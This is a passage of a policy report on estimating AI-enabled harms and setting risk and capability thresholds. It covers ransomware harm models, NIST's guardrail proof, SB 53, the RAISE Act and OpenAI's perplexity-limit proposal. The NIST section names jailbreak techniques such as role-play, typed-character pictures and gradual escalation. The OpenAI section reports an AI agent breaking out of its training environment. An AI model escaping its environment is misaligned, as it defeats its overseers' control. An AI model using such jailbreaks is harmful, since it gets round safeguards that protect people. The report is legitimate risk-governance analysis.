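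For more ordinary harms, an assessor can try backtesting the model, which means running it on past years and comparing its results with the records. The model must use only information that was available at the time, or its designer can adjust it until it fits. Even for cyberattacks, sources often disagree about the damage, and the records rarely show what AI contributed. AI's contribution will become harder to estimate as fewer attackers work without it.

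An assessor can do a sensitivity analysis without records, by changing one input at a time and seeing how much the result moves. The earlier ransomware example had 50 gangs, 4 attempts per gang, a 0.12 chance of success and $2m of damage per success, which came to $48m a year without AI. The ranges below are invented.

| Input | Plausible range | Yearly harm |
|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 20 to 200 | $19m to $192m |
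| Damage per success | $1m to $4m | $24m to $96m |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.10 to 0.15 | $40m to $60m |

The number of gangs matters most, so a ministry with money for one study should spend it on counting them. It should also check whether its decision changes within these ranges. If offline backups are worth their price even at $19m a year, the ministry can buy them now. But a sensitivity analysis tests only the inputs in the formula, so it would not reveal that the formula leaves out new gangs attracted by news of large ransoms.

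Researchers can also test one part of a risk model at a time. An experiment might measure how much a language model helps novice hackers with a single step, and an assessor could compare the result with the specialists' estimate for that step. The laboratory trial in biology was such a test, and AI helped much less than the forecasters had expected. Jackson and colleagues consider such experiments underused. They are more cautious about using language models in place of specialists, because those models have much the same design as the systems whose risk they are estimating.

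Their most practical suggestion is to keep a record of every assumption, with the evidence for it and the assessor's confidence in it. The record for the ransomware estimate might include "hospitals do not change their defences" and "gangs can use the best AI models freely". When a much better model comes out or a new kind of attack appears, staff can look up which assumptions may have failed and redo the parts of the estimate that depend on them. The workshop's participants generally preferred updating after such events to relying only on a fixed schedule.

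### What the attacks of autumn 2026 could test

A rise in AI-assisted attacks this autumn gave assessors reason to check their assumptions. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, November 2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring (Nippon.com, *Double Trouble*, November 2026). That is about 52 a day, at least seven times the spring rate.

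The NCSC had forecast that by 2027 AI tools would "almost certainly" make attackers better at exploiting known flaws, which would increase the number of attacks on systems without the latest security fixes. This autumn's attacks seem to fit that forecast. The NCSC described them as faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. But the NCSC didn't forecast how large the increase would be, so a rise of 5% would fit as well as a rise of 500%.

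In Murray and colleagues' numerical estimates from December 2025, the number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause of change. That finding may be wrong if attackers have become faster and more persistent. Testing it would require separate counts of attackers and attempts. The British and Japanese figures don't include these, but security firms might have them.

The size of the estimates is even harder to test. Murray and colleagues estimated average yearly damage in dollars for particular kinds of attack, while the Japanese figure counts reports of breaches over 16 days. One break-in at a company that stores data for hundreds of clients could produce hundreds of reports. Many of the Japanese breaches are thought to involve AI, but nobody has published how many would have happened without it. The estimates also refer to specific levels of AI capability, such as that of the best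 models of autumn 2025. The NCSC says that attackers this autumn used cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models, which may not match any of those levels.

Serious attacks were already increasing before this autumn. Quinn reports in *UK Facing 4 Major Cyber-Attacks Each Week, Warns NCSC* that the NCSC handled 204 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before. Someone who extended that trend would have expected many more attacks in 2026 without knowing anything about new AI models. AI may also have contributed to the earlier rise, so the trend is not a reliable baseline for attacks without AI.

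Assessors could set up a better test for 2027 by publishing 90% ranges now for twenty quantities, such as the number of breaches reported to Japan's regulator that year and the share of them that begin with an unpatched flaw. About eighteen of the ranges should contain the true value. If only ten did, the assessors' ranges for other quantities would probably be too narrow as well. This would test their forecasts of attacks, but not their estimates of how many attacks AI caused.

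### What NIST's proof shows

On 9 June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof by Apostol Vassilev, one of its senior scientists, about the limits of AI security. According to the announcement, no finite set of guardrails (the rules and filters that block harmful requests) can withstand every prompt an attacker might write. Much of threat-based assessment would be pointless if this meant that nobody could estimate how secure an AI system is.

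The theorem in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) is narrower than its announcement. Vassilev adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a fixed set of mathematical rules will always leave some true statements unproved. The version he uses concerns the length of computer programs. Some prompts are so irregular that only programs longer than a given length *n* can output them. Vassilev shows that when *n* is large enough, no checker can prove that any particular prompt forbidden by a policy is this irregular, although infinitely many forbidden prompts are.

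The proof works by contradiction. If a checker could prove the fact about some prompt, a program could search through all the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until it found such a proof, and then output the prompt. Apart from a fixed part, this program needs only about log₂ *n* bits to store *n*, so for large *n* it is much shorter than *n* bits. It would then have output a prompt that no program that short can output, which is impossible.

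The unprovable statement is therefore about how long a program has to be, not about whether a prompt is harmful or gets past the guardrails. The theorem alone does not support Vassilev's conclusion that some prompts will evade any policy, because it also applies to a chatbot that refuses every message, and no prompt can get past that chatbot's guardrails. Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which limit prompt length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a complete list of the forbidden ones could exist in principle, but it would be far too long to compile.

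Actual attacks provide better evidence for the conclusion. Vassilev describes people getting past guardrails by hiding a request in a role-play, spelling out words in pictures made of typed characters, or escalating gradually over a conversation. He also cites tests in which such attacks on AI agents succeeded nearly every time. It is sensible to assume that some prompt will get past the guardrails of any chatbot useful enough to answer a wide range of questions.

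Even so, the existence of such a prompt does not show how often attackers will find it or how much harm they will do. Suppose one system's guardrails fail on 1 attempt in 50 and another's on 1 in a billion. Neither system is perfectly secure, but an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts is almost certain to get past the first and has about a one-in-a-million chance of getting past the second. An assessor can still estimate these rates in advance. The proof also does not apply to harms that involve no attacker, such as confusion between two drug names.

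If guardrails can never be complete, test results for them will go out of date as attackers invent new methods. NIST recommends constantly searching for new attacks, regularly updating the guardrails, and planning how to limit the damage and recover quickly. The goal is to make a new attack require more resources than attackers have. The hospital's supplier could measure this by recording how many hours skilled testers need to find a new way past the guardrails, and whether an update raises the number. An increase from 10 hours to 200 would be a real improvement, but a gang that expected a $2m ransom would still find 200 hours worth spending.

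## Deciding in advance how much risk is too much

Once a company has estimated that ransomware gangs would do an extra $52.8m of damage a year with an AI model's help, somebody still has to decide whether that is acceptable and whether to release the model. The timing of that decision matters because a company has strong incentives to call a risk acceptable in hindsight, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Setting a limit beforehand makes this harder, but it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate.

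### Three kinds of limit

A limit can apply to a harm, the probability of that harm, or something the model can do. The table shows each kind of limit for a ransomware attack on hospitals, using invented numbers.

| Kind of limit | Example | What someone must know to apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | The model must not contribute to an attack on hospitals that does over $1bn of damage | Whether such an attack has happened, and what the model contributed |
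| Probability of the harm | The model must not raise the chance of such an attack by more than 1 in 1,000 a year | The chance of an attack with and without the model |
| Capability | The developer must add safeguards before release if the model can lock the records and backups on a test network in more than half of its attempts | The model's test results |

A harm limit alone is little help before release, because nobody can promise that an attack will never happen. Adding a probability turns it into a risk threshold, which an assessor can compare with an estimate of the risk. A capability threshold doesn't specify damage or likelihood, but a developer can test whether a model has reached it.

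The wording of a risk threshold affects how strict it is. A limit on harm within twelve months, for example, could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. It also matters whether the threshold covers one scenario or several together. American rocket launches used to have separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast. A single limit of 100 in a million for all three replaced them, so the total allowed stayed about the same. If a regulator applied a limit of 1 in 1,000 separately to each of Murray and colleagues' nine cyberattack scenarios, it would allow a total of nearly 9 in 1,000.

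Where AI worsens an existing danger, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. They leave open whether the baseline should include AI models already in use. If the limit were $60m of added harm a year, and each new model added $50m more than the one before, a developer who compared each model only with its predecessor could approve every release. After six releases, AI would be adding $300m of harm a year.

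### Aviation's one in a billion

In American aviation, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing its flight and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Koessler and colleagues take this figure from a 1988 Federal Aviation Administration document. By the rule of three, checking it through flying alone would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or 1,000 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year. So engineers have to calculate the probability from the failure rates of smaller parts, as in a fault tree.

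Regulators can still enforce the limit because it specifies an event and a unit of exposure, and because they certify one design at a time, as Khlaaf noted. A manufacturer has to show regulators that its design is safe enough before they approve it.

A general-purpose AI model has no obvious equivalent of the flight hour, because an hour of use by a patient is not comparable to an hour of use by a ransomware gang. The hospital's medicines assistant is closer to an aircraft because it has one purpose and the hospital can count its conversations. A regulator could therefore set a risk limit per 10,000 conversations and ask for evidence that the assistant stays within it.

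### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's most advanced AI model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1bn in damage. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the most advanced developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and share their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law also creates ways to report critical safety incidents and extends protection for whistleblowers.

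The definition of catastrophe gives numbers for the harm but not for its probability, so two developers could both use it and accept very different risks. One might consider a 1 in 1,000 chance of a billion-dollar attack "material", while another might consider it material only if the chance were at least 1 in 20.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same definition and requires identical safety frameworks, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee and enforce the law. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the act on 19 December 2025 and the final amendment on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

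The EU AI Act has a Code of Practice for companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. Signatories agree to estimate and model systemic risks using "state of the art" methods. The Code does not define these methods, and Jackson and colleagues report that there is no consensus on what they are. One company could argue that a simulation with thousands of runs qualifies, and another that a few carefully written scenarios do.

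The AI Act also sets a threshold for training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. It classifies general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk and imposes additional duties on their providers. Training compute is easy to measure and to forecast before training starts, but it is a very poor guide to harm. Koessler and colleagues would use it only to identify models that need a closer look.

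NIST's AI RMF does not prescribe a level of tolerable risk. Where no law or professional guideline sets one, organisations should define a "reasonable" tolerance themselves. NIST says that if a system presents unacceptable risks, such as catastrophic ones, development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage them. But a company that wants to continue can influence whether a risk counts as unacceptable through the tolerance it chooses.

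### Why developers test capabilities

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risks. The agreement let them define the thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or other factors. Koessler and colleagues examined the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that year and found that all three used capabilities.

One practical reason for this choice is that a developer can test what a model does before releasing it, and the results are much less uncertain than an estimate of harm. To estimate the harm, the developer would also need to know how many people want to attack hospitals and how well the hospitals defend themselves. Governments keep some of this information secret.

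The objection to capability thresholds is that harm depends on more than what a model can do. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that was. A threshold set this way may be too strict if attackers can't get hold of the model, or if their targets have good defences. Thresholds for different dangers may also allow very different levels of risk. A company could then spend heavily on preventing persuasion by AI while accepting a much larger risk from cyberattacks, without deciding to.

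A test may also fail to detect a dangerous ability in time. Anthropic sets one threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel weapons. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), it treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

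This doubt is reasonable, because testers can't build a novel weapon to find out whether a model's design works. They have to draw conclusions from safer tasks, and a model could suddenly improve at a step that none of those tasks covers. Setting the threshold somewhat below the dangerous level would help if abilities grow gradually, but much less if they jump.

### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

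Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. A regulator or company first decides how much harm is acceptable. Assessors then build a risk model, such as a formula or a Bayesian network. They use it to find the capability at which the estimated harm exceeds the limit, and the developer tests for that capability.

The ransomware example shows how this works. There, the chance of reaching the servers depended on the hardest benchmark task the AI model could solve. If the other numbers stay the same, the yearly harm that AI adds to the $48m baseline is

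300 attempts × 0.7 (getting in) × chance of reaching the servers × 0.4 (locking records and backups) × $2m − $48m

| Hardest task the model can solve | Chance of reaching the servers | Harm that AI adds in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 8th easiest | 0.50 | $36.0m |
| 16th | 0.54 | $42.7m |
| 24th | 0.60 | $52.8m |
| 32nd | 0.70 | $69.6m |
| 40th | 0.80 | $86.4m |

Suppose a health ministry decides that AI may add at most $60m a year in harm. A model that can solve the 28th task, which is halfway between two rows, would add $61.2m, while one that stops at the 27th would add $59.1m. The capability threshold is therefore the 28th task, and a developer whose model solves it would need further safeguards before release. If those safeguards prevented three-quarters of the added harm, even a model that solved all forty tasks would add only $21.6m.

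The result depends heavily on the estimates. If there are twice as many gangs as estimated, every figure in the last column doubles, and even a model that can solve only the eight easiest tasks would add $72m. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues say that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them until estimates become more reliable. A company whose model crossed a threshold might have to notify its board or a regulator, or pay for more tests by outsiders, instead of automatically cancelling the release.

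They also suggest ways to discourage companies from understating risk. Different assessors could each estimate one step of an attack, so that nobody can easily skew the total. A regulator could check the company's reasoning or make its own estimate, but either would require considerable expertise.

Starting from a risk threshold has further advantages. The threshold can use the same unit for every danger, such as expected deaths, so a company can compare its spending on safeguards against cyberattacks with its spending on safeguards against biological weapons. A regulator can also leave the choice of safeguards to the company, which is useful when better ones may appear within months.

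### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI developers limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI argues that cautious developers will fall behind without shared rules. In September, it paused work on its strongest models after an AI agent broke out of its training environment, and it says the pause let competitors gain ground.

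OpenAI wants to measure progress by perplexity, as its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had proposed eight days earlier. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To calculate perplexity, a tester gives the model unfamiliar text and records the probability *p* that it assigned to each of the *N* tokens that actually came next:

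loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *N*, where *n* = *N*

perplexity = e^loss

If the model always gives the right token a probability of 0.25, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

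A model's perplexity may show a large increase in its general ability even if nobody thought to test the skill that turns out to be dangerous, which is an advantage over testing for a particular skill. Developers can also measure perplexity before the later stages of training.

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to collaborate on shared measures. But he cautioned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It does not depend on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic warned that a limit on the earlier stage would give developers a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning,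 which brings its own safety problems. Developers could also use the time under such a limit to find better training methods.

OpenAI's own models can have similar losses but different capabilities. Lorica notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although a change in how the models divide text may have affected the comparison. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's loss could have allowed most of the progress between those two models.

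Models also divide text into tokens differently, which makes it hard to compare companies. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 105. One divides the passage into 150 tokens and the other into 175, so their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.60. If the limit is crossed when loss per token falls below 0.65, only the second model would cross it. Davidmanheim says that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so comparing loss per token would put Anthropic closer to any limit. Measuring loss per character would remove this particular distortion.

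Deliberate gaming is harder to prevent. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) suggest that a developer could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its perplexity would make it look weaker than it is. They still think a perplexity limit would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing development, and could imagine it as part of a larger set of rules.

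OpenAI's proposal also lacks most of what makes the aviation standard enforceable. Constantin points out that it does not specify the first limit, who would check that developers comply, or what would happen if they didn't. Perplexity is an even less direct measure of harm than a hacking benchmark. To turn a perplexity limit into a limit on ransomware damage, an assessor would need to know how hacking ability varies with perplexity, in addition to everything in the hospital calculation.

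### The charge that thresholds have been weakened

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that capability thresholds have weakened safety standards. They write mainly about military AI, where they say developers have used fears of an arms race with China to justify rapid adoption that compromises safety. They say these developers replaced established limits on harm with vaguer promises about what models can do.

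They compare these promises with the "safety integrity levels" that engineers use for protective systems. The most demanding level allows a system to fail between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 of the times it is needed, and the least demanding allows between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. Some AI developers instead aim to show that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", without defining a catastrophe or giving an acceptable probability.

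Khlaaf and Myers West also object to how developers use the term "safety case". In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use, judged against a limit set in advance. They criticise Google DeepMind for proposing to base its safety targets on a safety case, because the company would then choose the standard as well as supply the evidence of meeting it.

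The criticism of vague wording is justified and also applies to Meta's references to "large-scale casualties" without a number. It is less convincing as an argument against capability thresholds in general, since the limit of 28 tasks in the ransomware example came directly from a limit in dollars. Khlaaf and Myers West also want assessors to evaluate AI one use at a time, but ransomware gangs will not tell assessors what they intend to do, so the developer needs a limit it can apply before release.

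### Who sets the level, and who bears the risk

Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set risk thresholds. Companies already decide how much risk to accept whenever they release a model, but they rarely state the level. Khlaaf and Myers West want legislatures, courts and civil society to deliberate on how much risk is acceptable. They cite Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, who held that in a democracy technical experts should estimate the risks and let others decide which are acceptable. They admit that agreeing on a level can take years or decades, which is a serious drawback when developers release new models every few months.

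Regulators in other industries have set acceptable levels of risk by looking at the risks people accept in daily life, by weighing costs and benefits, or, most often, by copying another industry or country. Copying still requires a difficult choice, because existing limits differ so much. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, British authorities accept a probability of 1 in a million a year for the transport of dangerous substances, while Swiss authorities consider even 1 in a billion unacceptable for fixed installations and tunnels.

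One compromise is to set two limits. For British nuclear plants, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between two such limits, a common rule is that operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Two limits could suit AI because estimates that differ by a factor of ten might still fall between them. However, "grossly disproportionate" leaves a company room to argue that a safeguard costs too much.

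A limit on total risk can also hide who bears it. In the hospital's trial, the assistant missed 7 urgent cases per 10,000 conversations overall, which is within a limit of 10, but it missed 35 per 10,000 among Arabic speakers. The hospital could require the assistant to meet the limit in every language, but it would need enough conversations in each language to check. American oil and gas facilities already have to meet stricter limits for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons.

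The people who bear the risk may also get little of the benefit. Maritime regulators have tried to calculate how much benefit justifies the risk of one death, using aviation companies' revenue as a measure of benefit. Koessler and colleagues warn that revenue would miss many of AI's benefits, such as scientific discoveries. Revenue also doesn't measure who receives the benefits. In the ransomware example, the developer earns money from the model, while hospitals pay for the attacks and patients wait longer because their operations are cancelled. If the developer sets the limit alone, hospitals and patients have no say in how many attacks are acceptable.
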